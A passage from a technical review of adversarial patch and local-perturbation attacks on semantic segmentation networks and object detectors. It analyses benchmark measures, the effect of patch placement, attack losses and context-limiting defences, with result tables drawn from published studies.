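Some of the increase may come from more computation, since five attacks take 250 steps in total and a single attack takes 50. When the team fixed the number of attacks at three and varied the number of steps, the error was higher at 200 or 250 steps than at 50. They argue that 50 steps are enough for consistent comparisons between networks, which may be true, but the absolute figures are too optimistic as a result. A fairer baseline for the five attacks would be one attack of 250 steps, or the worst of five attacks that start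 from different random perturbations and keep the full F.

### What the accumulated map measures

The accumulated map combines errors from several perturbations, but an attacker can put only one of them in M at a time, so the map is not the network's output for any single image. Suppose the road covers 60% of the pixels outside M and cars cover the other 40%. One attack makes the network mislabel all the road pixels and none of the car pixels, and another does the reverse. The accumulated map then has an accuracy of zero, yet under either attack the network labels at least 40% of these pixels correctly.

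The map sets a minimum for the damage from a single perturbation. If N attacks together cause a set of pixels to be misclassified, at least one of them must account for 1/N or more of the set. For the 100 × 100 region at 16/255, three attacks together removed about 66% of SegFormer's correct labels, so on average the best of the three removed at least 22%. The true figure is probably much higher, but the published accuracy doesn't show how much higher. For the 200 × 200 region, the first attack alone removed about 60%. We don't know whether any single perturbation could come close to 95%.

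Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues defend the measure on safety grounds. If the map marks a pixel as wrong, at least one perturbation within the limit can make the network mislabel it. A test based on one attack may count the same pixel as robust only because the optimiser found a perturbation that changes other pixels instead. That mistake is dangerous because the pixel could belong to a pedestrian.

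This argument is sound for individual pixels. It is the attack counterpart of the per-pixel certificates of Yatsura and colleagues. If a pixel is wrong in the map, no valid certificate for that region and limit could cover it. The argument is weaker for whole objects. A pedestrian disappears from the output only if most of the pedestrian's pixels change in the same attack, but the accumulated map could show a pedestrian as missing when the head, body and legs each vanished in a different attack.

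The map may also understate the possible damage, because a sixth attack or a better optimiser could change the prediction at a pixel where five attacks failed.

The published examples suggest that single attacks fall short for both reasons. In one SegFormer example, successive attacks changed different classes, as expected if the pixels' objectives conflict. In a PSPNet example, the third attack affected the entire image on its own, so a single perturbation could do nearly all the damage, but the first attack had failed to find it.

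With almost no extra work, an evaluation could report both the accuracy of the accumulated map and the lowest accuracy on any one attacked image from the same runs. Halmosi and colleagues report a score of the second kind, because they keep the most damaging of ten attacks for each image. A small gap between the two scores would mean that one perturbation can do nearly all the damage, while a large gap would suggest that the attacker has to choose what to hide.

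### The reversal between noise and attack

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found that the two SegFormers kept the highest accuracy outside the corrupted blocks under heavy noise or snow, but did badly under local attack. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone lost much more accuracy to strong noise but was far more robust to the attacks. The team attributes SegFormer's weakness to global attention and DeepLabV3's resistance to the limited reach of convolutions.

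A toy calculation shows how a network could do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose that a distant label depends on the average of some feature over a region of 10,000 pixels. If independent random noise changes the feature at each pixel by a typical amount s, most of the changes cancel out, and the average moves by only about s/100. An attacker can give every change the same sign, so the average moves by the full s. Averaging over this region therefore reduces the effect of noise about a hundredfold without reducing the effect of the attack. A network whose predictions depend mainly on nearby pixels averages out less noise, but a distant attacker also has less influence on its predictions.

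This can't be the whole explanation, because PSPNet averages over the whole image and still did badly under strong noise. An attack on a 200 × 200 region also reduced its accuracy substantially. The reversal therefore does not hold for every network that uses global context. The difference between fixed pooling weights and attention may matter.

The comparison has other limits. As with the noise results, the cause could be something in SegFormer's design or training other than attention. The noise covered blocks scattered across the image, while the attacks covered one small region in the centre. Accuracy was also scored on single images under noise but on the accumulated map under attack, which lowers the scores of SegFormer and PSPNet more than those of the other networks. A cleaner test would apply noise and attacks to the same central region, with the same limit on pixel change, and score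 single images in both cases.

### Whether weak attacks could explain the reversal

The reversal rests on stronger evidence for SegFormer's vulnerability than for DeepLabV3's robustness. Even a crude attack shows that SegFormer is vulnerable if it succeeds, but when an attack on DeepLabV3 fails, a better one might still succeed. Some of the convolutional networks' apparent robustness could therefore be due to a poor optimiser.

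Common attacks on segmentation networks are often weak. Matyasko and colleagues compared six attacks on several networks. Each attack ran for 300 steps and could change the whole image. The table shows the pixel accuracy after the cross-entropy attack and after the strongest of the six.

| Network | Dataset | Limit | Cross-entropy attack | Strongest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, normal training | Cityscapes | 0.25/255 | 22.1% | 6.5% |
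| PSPNet, trained on attacked images | Cityscapes | 1/255 | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| UPerNet (convolutional), trained on attacked images | ADE20K | 12/255 | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| Segmenter (transformer), trained on attacked images | ADE20K | 12/255 | 19.8% | 9.1% |

Their own attack, TsallisPGD, replaces the cross-entropy at each pixel with

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

where q is a number below 1 that sets which pixels the optimiser focuses on. Changing the loss in this way multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). At q = 0 the factor is simply p, so the pull of a fooled pixel with p = 0.01 shrinks to a hundredth, while that of a correct pixel with p = 0.99 hardly changes. By their analysis, the gradient is largest near p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. TsallisPGD moves q from −2 to 1 during the attack,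 so it starts with pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently and then shifts towards less certain ones.

They also ran attacks with q fixed at several values and kept the worst result. For UPerNet on PASCAL VOC at a limit of 12/255, accuracy was 52.4% with cross-entropy, 31.5% with the best single value of q and 27.2% with the combination. Most of the drop came from the better loss rather than from running several attacks. If local attacks behave the same way, a single, better perturbation might achieve much of SegFormer's rise from 0.6 to 0.95. The benchmark paper gives cross-entropy as an example of an attack loss but doesn't say clearly which loss was used.

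No single attack is always best. TsallisPGD gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of 21 settings. Halmosi and colleagues also found that different networks are vulnerable to different attacks, so a poorly chosen attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. For example, a DeepLabV3 that others had trained partly on attacked images had an image-by-image mIoU of 49.6% on clean images. One of the ten attacks lowered it only to 45.3%, while another lowered it to 0.6%.

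Some networks, however, keep part of their accuracy under strong attacks. When Halmosi and colleagues trained PSPNet only on attacked images, it kept 69.8% pixel accuracy on Cityscapes against all ten attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.3%, compared with 93.1% for a normally trained PSPNet. A high score under attack can therefore reflect real robustness, but confirming this requires testing with more than one attack.

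Weak attacks could explain the reversal only if they were weaker against convolutional networks than against transformers. The table shows little sign of this. On ADE20K at 12/255, cross-entropy overstated the convolutional UPerNet's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points and the transformer Segmenter's by 10.7. At 8/255, it overstated them by 7.7 and 5.8 points. Segmenter also kept more accuracy than UPerNet at 12/255, so transformers are not simply easier to attack. This is only a rough check, because both networks had special training and Segmenter is not SegFormer.

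An attack could still fail against some networks and not others because of how confident their predictions are. According to *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, attacking pixels to which the network assigns a confidence of 1 has hardly any effect. The formulas of Matyasko and colleagues imply the same, since the gradient vanishes as p approaches 1, whatever the value of q. If DeepLabV3 were more confident than SegFormer, gradient attacks would be less effective against it even if it were no more robust. Publishing each network's confidence on clean images would make this easy to check.

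Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks, limited to changes of 8/255 over the whole image, reduced normally trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 networks to 0.00% pixel accuracy on Cityscapes. DeepLabV3 therefore has no general resistance to small changes. If it withstands a change of 16/255 in the centre of the frame, it must be because the change does not affect predictions far enough away or because the attack was too weak.

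Limited reach seems the more likely main reason. Nakka and Salzmann used a different objective and up to 100 steps, and still found that changes 50 pixels away barely affected FCN, while networks with more context were affected. But neither Halmosi and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues confined their attacks to a region, so the size of DeepLabV3's advantage remains uncertain. Measuring it would require running their stronger attacks inside M, against all 14 networks, until more steps no longer lower the accuracy.

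## Experiments that move the patch

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues ran nearly all their attacks in the centre of the frame, but a real poster could appear wherever the image shows a wall. Researchers can test different aspects of how position affects the damage by moving a finished patch around the image, optimising a new patch at each position, or training a single patch on random positions.

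### Moved, re-optimised and position-trained patches

Moving a finished patch shows how much harm that patch does in different places, which depends partly on where it was optimised. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) tested this on image classifiers by placing patches on the most salient part of the image, on the least salient part, or at random. The experiments paired each placement rule during optimisation with each rule during testing. Patches generally worked best when the two rules matched, and this mattered more than whether the region was salient. So a patch optimised for the centre may fail in a corner even if the network is just as vulnerable to patches optimised for that corner.

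Optimising a new patch at each position avoids this problem. It shows how much damage an attacker could do from each position if they chose it in advance. But when a patch does little damage, the result doesn't show whether the position is safe or the search failed to find an effective patch.

Training a patch at random positions shows whether it can do damage wherever it is placed. Nakka and Salzmann considered this for their universal perturbation but found the optimisation unstable, so they fixed the perturbation in the centre. Mirsky (2021) had more success with a patch that makes a segmentation network assign a chosen class to a distant target region. In tests of five architectures with eight encoders on CamVid, a set of street scenes, the patch changed the target's class with a success rate of up to 93% on average. An example in *IPatch* shows one patch working on different images and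 at different positions and scales. The training added variation gradually, which may have kept it stable. A high average could still include positions where the patch does nothing.

### Centre against corner

In the benchmark's position test, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues re-optimised the perturbation for each position. They attacked a 200 × 200 region in the centre of each image and another in the bottom-left corner, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and compared the relative corruption error (RCE) outside the attacked region. The error hardly changed for the two SegFormers. It varied more overall for the convolutional networks, with a gap between centre and corner of about 0.05 for BiSeNet with a ResNet-101 backbone and 0.06 for PSPNet.

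SegFormer's gap is small because the network is similarly weak in both places, much like network A in the earlier example. Its RCE in the centre had already reached about 0.95 after five attacks, and RCE cannot exceed 1, so the gap between two positions near that ceiling must be small. Of the three placement quantities defined earlier, the benchmark reports only something like position sensitivity, but worst-placement error matters more for safety.

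The gap for PSPNet is also smaller than expected from convolution alone. In the earlier example with a 505-pixel receptive field, a corner patch could reach about a third as many clean pixels as a central one. If damage were proportional to reach, a gap of 0.06 would imply an RCE of only 0.09 for the central patch. PSPNet lost far more than that, so the corner patch must have done nearly as much damage as the central one. This fits PSPNet's global pooling, which gives a corner the same weight as the centre.

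Two positions are too few to find the worst one, though, and the optimiser could account for some of a gap this small.

### Six placements on SegFormer

In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested more placements on a SegFormer trained on ADE20K. They used a 150 × 150 patch and chose a complete set of false labels for each image. The "Permute" setting replaces every class in the scene with one that isn't there but keeps the outlines. The "Strip" setting arranges the false labels in horizontal bands unrelated to the scene.

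The scores below are the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's false labels, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Placement | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 49.3% | 40.0% |
| Lower right | 48.7% | 40.1% |
| Top left | 47.5% | 39.2% |
| Top right | 46.6% | 38.8% |
| Centre | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| Random | 50.3% | 42.8% |

(The labels of the first two rows may be swapped, because the lower-left scores match those that Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for their default position, the lower right. The difference is less than one point.)

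A patch does the most damage at the centre in both settings, but the most damaging corner scores within about three points of the centre for Permute and seven for Strip. Patch size matters more than placement, since increasing the patch's side from 125 to 150 pixels raised the scores by 8 and 10 points.

These results come from a different dataset and attack, but they match the benchmark's finding that position makes little difference to SegFormer. They also make the ceiling a less likely explanation. A patch with 175-pixel sides raised the Permute score to 55.6%, so the attack still had room to improve.

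Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the placement test on a convolutional network. They compared architectures with the patch in the lower right corner, where the Permute score was 7.0% for FCN, which has no attention, and 79.2% for a network with a DeiT transformer backbone. A corner patch gives a convolutional network the greatest advantage, because much of the area the patch could affect lies outside the image. A central patch might narrow the gap, but probably not enough to reverse the ranking.

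### Searching for the weakest region

The tests above use positions chosen by the researchers. Nakka and Salzmann instead let an optimiser choose which parts of the background to perturb. They divided the static background of a Cityscapes image into tiles of 60 × 120 pixels and minimised

λ₂ Σ_t ‖M_t · δ‖₂ + λ₁ ‖δ‖₂² + J_t,

where M_t is the mask of tile t, δ is the perturbation, and J_t is the attack objective described earlier. The middle term keeps the whole perturbation small. The first term adds up the size of the perturbation in each tile, without squaring it. This penalty, known as group sparsity, tends to reduce the change in most tiles to exactly zero, leaving only the tiles that help the attack most.

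Nakka and Salzmann then kept the tiles with the largest changes and optimised again without the first term. The table shows the share of target pixels (those on vehicles and other things that can move) that the network gave the attacker's label.

| Network | 25% of background kept | 10% kept | 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN | 23% | 9% | 4.5% |
| DANet | 64% | 30% | 21% |
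| PSPNet | 70% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet | 78% | 64% | 44% |

At 512 × 1024 pixels, 5% of the background is about three tiles. Changing that area caused PSANet to relabel 44% of the target pixels. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that a small sticker could make moving objects disappear from the network's output. The experiment only partly supports this, because the perturbation was digital, fitted to one image, and could cover several separate tiles.

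We also don't know how much the search itself contributed. Measuring that would require attacking the same number of randomly chosen tiles at similar distances from the targets. The 2019 version of the paper reports a second test, on PASCAL VOC, but its figures for FCN and PSANet are identical to the Cityscapes figures. This looks like a copying error, so these figures can't count as independent confirmation.

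*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimised both the position and the content of patches to train classifiers against them.

### Patches on uncertain regions

A less computationally demanding way to choose a position is to look for places where the network's predictions are already uncertain. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured this uncertainty with predictive entropy, which is low when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability over many. On Cityscapes, SegFormer's predictions were most uncertain for poles, so *OmniPatch* placed a universal 200 × 200 patch, covering 1.9% of the frame, on uncertain pixels in or near the areas that SegFormer labelled as pole.

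They trained the patch first on SegFormer alone, then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, and tested it on four networks not used in training. The table shows ordinary mIoU, so lower scores mean more damage.

| Network | Clean | Patch in centre | Random position | Uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer (used in training) | 74.3% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| PIDNet-S (used in training) | 87.0% | 82.9% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
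| PIDNet-M | 86.8% | 81.9% | 80.4% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 60.4% |

Placing the patch in the uncertain regions lowered the networks' scores by 3 to 9 points more than placing it at random. For PIDNet-M, the drop grew from about 6 points to 13.

A patch in the centre did the least harm to five of the six networks, although the centre is usually assumed to be the worst position. One reason may be that this patch mostly affects predictions near it. In the published examples, the errors cluster around the patch, so the damage depends on which objects are nearby. Poles are thin and often stand beside traffic lights and signs. These objects cover few pixels, but each of their classes counts as much as road in mIoU. The worst position could well be different under pixel accuracy.

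Simply covering these objects does not explain the damage, because a patch of random content, apparently placed in the same kind of region, lowered PIDNet-M's score by only about 0.6 points. But Aggarwal and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained a new patch for each placement rule. If they moved a patch trained on uncertain regions, part of its advantage there could come from being tested in the kind of region it was trained on.

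Joint training helped the patch transfer to other networks. An earlier patch trained on PIDNet-S alone did no more harm to PIDNet-M than random content did. However, all four unseen networks are convolutional, and two belong to the same family as PIDNet-S. The experiment is therefore evidence that a patch trained on a mixed pair transfers to other convolutional networks, but it did not test transfer to an unseen transformer.

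SegFormer lost only 6.6 points, the least of the six, even though the team had trained the patch on it. In the benchmark, by contrast, it collapsed. The attacks differ in several ways, and SegFormer received smaller images here, but the result suggests that a network vulnerable to perturbations fitted to one image may still resist a universal patch.

### A dense map for classification

The largest placement study concerns image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ten existing patches, each at three sizes, in two-pixel steps across 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. The resulting dataset, PatchMap, records how a ResNet-50 classifier responded to more than 100 million placements.

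Kimhi and colleagues call their benchmark "spatially exhaustive", which describes the spacing of the grid better than the coverage of the dataset. They ran about 110 million of the roughly 19 billion possible combinations of image, patch, size and position, or 0.6%. Leaving out placements that overhang the frame explains only a small part of the difference.

Weak spots recurred across images, and position had a large effect within each image. A 50 × 50 patch optimised to look like a plate fooled the classifier on 39% of images at a random position, but on 84% at the most damaging position for each image. Even a 10 × 10 patch, which covers 0.2% of the image, fooled it at some position on 69% of images. With thousands of positions tried per image, though, some of these errors may occur because the patch covers a crucial detail. Testing a plain grey square at the same positions would show how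 many errors come from covering alone.

Kimhi and colleagues also tried to predict good positions without querying the classifier. They used a segmentation network to find the main object and put the patch where it covered as much of that object as possible. They report that this raised attack success by 8 percentage points over random placement and 13 over a fixed position. In their figures for the largest plate patch on four normally trained classifiers, the gain over random placement is smaller, about 6.5 points, while the gain over a fixed position is still 13. On ResNet-50, guided placement had a 46% success rate, compared with 84% for the best position in each image.

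These weak spots can't be applied directly to segmentation, because a patch on the main object hides what the classifier needs to recognise, whereas a test of spatial robustness scores pixels that the patch leaves uncovered. The method would still transfer, and a map for one network might help with others. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) found that effective positions on a target object have similar distributions across models. It also modelled these distributions with several peaks, so a search that starts from one position could miss a better one elsewhere.

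### What a map for segmentation would cost

No equally dense map seems to exist for segmentation. The closest equivalent for a task with per-pixel output is a study of optical flow, the estimation of how far each pixel moves between two frames. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) moved a patch over driving scenes in steps of 25 pixels, which gives a 102 × 102 patch about 576 positions per image at their resolution.

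Their patch was a hand-designed pattern of black and white stripes. It wasn't trained at any position, so this test avoids the mismatch between training and test positions. The table shows the average distance in pixels between predicted and true motion.

| Network | No patch | Median placement | Worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
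| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |

A typical patch placement did no measurable harm to PWC-Net or RAFT, but the worst placement in each image raised the error by 34% for PWC-Net and 48% for RAFT. A test at a few arbitrary positions could easily have missed these increases.

A similar map for segmentation would be computationally feasible with a finished patch. The estimates below are for one network, one 200 × 200 patch and the 500 Cityscapes validation images at full size. They assume a GPU can process 50 images per second and each optimisation step takes as long as three ordinary runs of the network. For the re-optimised patch, they also assume three attacks of 50 steps at every position, as in the benchmark.

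| Grid step | Positions per image | Finished patch | Re-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 382,025 | 44 GPU-days | 55 GPU-years |
| 16 pixels | 6,032 | 17 GPU-hours | 310 GPU-days |
| 100 pixels | 171 | 29 GPU-minutes | 9 GPU-days |

Relative to image width, a 16-pixel step on a Cityscapes frame is about as fine as PatchMap's two-pixel step. At that spacing, mapping a finished patch on all 14 of the benchmark's networks would take about ten GPU-days if they all ran at the assumed speed. Re-optimising the patch at every position would take about 12 GPU-years. A sensible compromise would be to re-optimise on the 100-pixel grid, then search more finely around several of the worst positions. This would still give only a lower bound on worst-placement error, but a much tighter one than testing two positions.

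### What else changes when the patch moves

A dense map would still not explain why some positions are worse than others, because moving a patch also changes what it covers. A patch over a car's front half may make the network mislabel the rest of the car by hiding evidence alone. One can separate this effect from the attack's by putting a patch with meaningless content in the same place and comparing the results. This comparison is needed at every position, because the harm from covering part of the scene also varies with position.

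If the score excludes the pixels under the patch, moving the patch also changes which pixels are scored. A central patch may remove small, distant cars from the score, whereas a patch at the bottom of the frame removes mostly road. RCE corrects for differences in clean accuracy, but not for how easily an attack can flip the remaining labels.

The optical flow study shows that including these pixels can also mislead. Schrodi and colleagues pasted the patch at the same place in both frames and set the true motion under it to zero. With the patch at a median position, RAFT's error fell from 5.86 to 5.49, probably because the patch replaced regions whose motion was hard to estimate with one where the right answer was zero. The network had not become any better at estimating motion in the rest of the scene.

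The simplest remedy when comparing two patch positions is to score only the pixels outside both. Two separate 200 × 200 regions exclude 3.8% of a full-size Cityscapes frame. This doesn't work for a dense map of positions, because the patch covers every pixel at some position. One could instead choose a fixed fooling region, such as the cars in the frame, test only placements that don't overlap it, and report the patch's distance from it.

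The image border limits a patch's reach and may also change a network's internal features nearby, because many networks fill the area beyond the border with zeros. For a camera with a fixed field of view, these effects are part of the risk to be measured. But they make it hard to tell whether a corner patch did little damage because of the border or because of the objects around it.

Cropping could separate the effect of a patch's distance from the image border from the effect of the background behind it. An experimenter could cut two overlapping windows of the same size from a wide street image with a patch on one wall, so that the wall is near the middle of one window and near the edge of the other. The patch and the wall behind it would be identical in both windows, but their distance from the border would differ. Scoring only the pixels that appear in both windows would keep the scored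 objects the same. The windows would still contain different surroundings at their far ends, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test on many scenes and compare each window with the same window without the patch.

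## Patches away from the object in object detection

If a patch changes the predicted class of a tenth of a pedestrian's pixels, the segmentation map still shows most of the pedestrian. An object detector, however, either reports the pedestrian or doesn't, and how easily a patch elsewhere in the image can change that result depends on how the detector turns scores into boxes.

### From scores to boxes

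Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, attacked YOLOv2, a one-pass detector. For a 416 × 416 image, YOLOv2 uses a grid of 13 × 13 cells and predicts five candidate boxes per cell, 845 in total. Each candidate has an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object), a probability for each category given that there is an object, and offsets that set the position and size of the box. The final score for a category is the objectness score multiplied by that category's probability.

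After the detector drops candidate boxes below a confidence threshold, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes near-duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Suppose a candidate box on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.9, so its score is their product, 0.72. A patch elsewhere in the image lowers the person probability to 0.5, and the score falls to 0.40. The detector then misses the pedestrian if its threshold is 0.5, but still reports it if the threshold is 0.25. To create a false pedestrian, the patch would have to raise both objectness and person probability in a cell that contains only road. To move a box, it would have to change the box's offsets.

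NMS cannot remove an object on its own, since the highest-scoring box in any overlapping group survives. But if a badly placed box outscores a well-placed one, NMS can keep the bad box and delete the good one. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack confidence, box position and NMS together, arguing that an intact stage can make up for a disrupted one. Their NMS term is puzzling because minimising it, as printed, pushes high-scoring boxes apart, which makes them less likely to suppress each other. Minimising it also lowers the boxes' scores, which may explain any benefit.

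Attacking box position alone seems hard. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tried to reduce only the overlap between predicted and original boxes. The overlap fell to about 0.6, but confidence stayed high and the attack failed on every image.

Detection errors are more abrupt than pixel errors in segmentation. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a patch can lower a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.55 without any visible effect, but a further drop to 0.49 removes the whole person from the output. Object size also matters less, because a missed distant car counts as one error, just like a missed nearby one.

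### What average precision counts

The usual score is average precision (AP). An evaluator sorts all predicted boxes of one category by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over categories. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true box is at least 0.5.

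Requiring an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 makes some harmless errors look serious. If a box keeps its size but shifts sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which falls below 0.5 once s exceeds one third. A box shifted 25 pixels sideways on a pedestrian 60 pixels wide therefore counts as both a missed person and a false detection. Cao and colleagues object that a car would still brake for such a box, or for several small boxes on parts of the same person. In their examples, mAP drops to nearly zero although the detector still finds part of every person.

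They propose a stricter definition, where an attack succeeds on a person only if no predicted box touches that person's original box. But they count an image as a success if the attack succeeds on even one person in it, so the new score isn't always lower than the older ones. When they trained a patch on YOLOv3 with an existing method and tested it on YOLOv5, the new success rate was 45.7%, while 39.6% of people had no correct box. Crowds can raise the new score by giving the attack more chances, or lower it by making it more likely that a neighbour's box touches the missing person's original box. Reporting the share of people with no overlapping box, alongside the share of images, would make the figures easier to interpret.

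A patch can also lower AP without affecting the detection of any real object. If a detector still finds all ten cars but the patch produces ten false car boxes with higher confidence, precision cannot exceed 50%, so AP falls from 100% to 50% or less. To measure influence on distant objects, Saha and colleagues removed false boxes at the patch from the score. This corresponds to leaving out the pixels under a patch in segmentation.

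### The corner patch of 2019

In what they called a blindness attack, Saha and colleagues put a 100 × 100 patch in the top-left corner of each 416 × 416 image, covering just under 6% of it. For each of the 20 categories in PASCAL VOC, they kept only images in which no object of that category overlapped the patch. They then optimised the patch to lower the category's probability at the grid cells that contained its objects, leaving the objectness score out of the objective.

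Fitting a patch to each image lowered mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%. Average precision fell from 75.6% to 59.9% for people and from 79.9% to 62.3% for cars. Trains and aeroplanes lost about 35 points each, while dining tables lost only five. The controls barely changed mAP, which was 76.33% with a white patch in the same corner, 76.20% with random noise, and 75.93% with an out-of-place patch.

Universal patches, each trained on half the images for one category and tested on the other half, lowered mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%. Surprisingly, they did as well as patches fitted to single images, even though fitting a patch to one image is easier. The likely reason is that the per-image attack ran for at most 250 steps, whereas the universal patch for aeroplanes had about 68,000. A longer per-image attack would probably have done more damage.

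Attacking objectness instead of category, with 2,000 steps per image, also reduced mAP, to 58.49%. In a third test, the patch was meant to make the detector give every object in the image one chosen label. Measured against those false labels, the detector's mAP rose from 0% to 18.61%.

On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, Saha and colleagues found that a universal patch reduced AP from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for pedestrians. They cropped a square from the middle of each wide frame and used the detector they had trained on VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. The patch might have affected a detector trained on street scenes differently.

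Two details of the scoring affect how these numbers apply to a car. Saha and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.005, so a pedestrian whose score fell from 0.72 to 0.10 could still count as found. At a realistic threshold, more people might have gone undetected than the AP suggests. On the other hand, the attack mainly changes an object's category, and AP for "person" does not distinguish a pedestrian the detector misses from one it labels as something else, for whom a car might still brake.

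*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) reports a broader effect on YOLOv3, in which a patch suppressed nearly all detections in the image, including those of objects far from the patch. Both networks are now several generations old, so neither result is a good guide to how strongly current detectors would react.

### Two attempts to limit context

Shrinking the receptive field is a simple way to keep a corner patch from affecting the detection of distant objects. Saha and colleagues did this by replacing the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which don't combine information from neighbouring positions. They also tried two less drastic changes.

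The first penalises influence from outside the box. Let y be the detector's confidence in an object with box B, and let A be the values of an intermediate layer, with position (i, j) and channel k. The influence of a position is

β_ij = Σ_k |∂y / ∂A_ij^k|.

During training, an extra term encourages a larger share of the total influence (β) to come from inside the box (B), with an ideal share of 1. If the influences add up to 10 and 6 of that comes from inside the box, the share is 0.6.

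The second changes the training images. Saha and colleagues cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and blurred the object's edges, so that its surroundings no longer helped identify it.

They optimised new universal patches against each network.

| Network | Clean mAP | mAP with patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 76.9% | 56.2% | 20.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11.3 |
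| Out-of-context training | 65.7% | 60.4% | 5.3 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0.0 |
| Training on attacked images, 30 steps per patch | 70.5% | 50.5% | 20.0 |

The gradient penalty nearly halves the loss and lowers clean mAP by less than one point. Out-of-context training makes the detector much less sensitive to the patch, but lowers clean mAP by 11 points. For people, AP under attack was 64.3% with out-of-context training, which is lower than the 65.2% with no defence, and 67.1% with the gradient penalty. For cars under attack, out-of-context training did better than the penalty, with 71.0% against 68.8%, but the 1 × 1 network did better than both, at 74.1%.

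The penalty may have reduced the network's use of context less than the table suggests. It acts on an intermediate layer, where values at positions inside the box already depend on pixels outside it. It also controls only the share of influence that comes from outside the box, which the network can lower by raising influence inside the box without reducing it outside. Perhaps most importantly, the attack follows gradients, and the defence trains the network to have small gradients where the attacker needs them, so the optimiser might fail even though a damaging patch exists. Testing the defended network with patches optimised on other detectors, or found by a gradient-free search, would help settle this.

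### Whether context is the cause

The corner patch covered none of the attacked objects, and white or noisy patches in the same place had no effect. The damage must therefore have come from the patch's content, through connections that carry information across the image. Cutting those connections in the 1 × 1 network removed the effect, which supports this explanation.

Saha and colleagues also attribute the attack to contextual reasoning, meaning that the detector uses the surrounding scene to decide what an object is. This is harder to establish because a patch could work in two ways. It may exploit something the detector has learned about scenes, such as that boats are usually on water. It could also produce extreme internal values that overwhelm the features of distant objects, without resembling any scene the network has learned about. Both mechanisms would use the same connections and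 stop working in the 1 × 1 network, so testing that network would not distinguish them.

The out-of-place patch is some evidence against a purely semantic explanation, since odd content alone did not mislead the detector. Out-of-context training suggests that semantics do matter, because weakening the link between objects and scenes reduced the attack's effect. But that training also teaches the network to handle pasted material, which may help against any patch. One could separate these two effects by training with pasted objects that match their new scene and comparing the results.

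An object that doesn't overlap the patch may still be right next to it, so grouping the lost detections by distance from the patch would show how much of the effect is long-range. The filter also changed the mix of objects, removing 52% of the images with cats but only 15% of those with bottles, presumably because large objects reach the corner more often.

More recent work confirms that detectors use pixels outside the box, but does not show that distant patches can exploit them. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, looked for minimal sets of pixels that are enough for a detection when a neutral value replaces all other pixels. They tested YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR. About 62% of these sets were not fully inside the detector's box, but a set with a single pixel just outside the box counts the same as one that lies mostly in the background.

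They then blurred, shifted or otherwise disturbed these pixels once, without optimisation. For YOLO, disturbing the ones outside the box removed the detection in 3.3% of cases, and disturbing the ones inside removed it in 7.8%. For RT-DETR, the rates were 0.07% and 0.10%. Successful changes outside the box covered a smaller area. In one example, a slight blur outside the box removed the detection of a cake, but the detector's confidence had been only 0.273 before the blur.

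Defenders can also use context. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a system that flags objects that don't fit their surroundings, such as a speed limit sign where the rest of the scene suggests a stop sign. In most of their tests, it separated attacked from clean regions with an area under the ROC curve above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They assume that the attacker perturbs one object or one background region. The result may not extend to a corner patch that alters the features of many objects at once, because such a patch would also corrupt the evidence that the check relies on.

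### On the object or beside it

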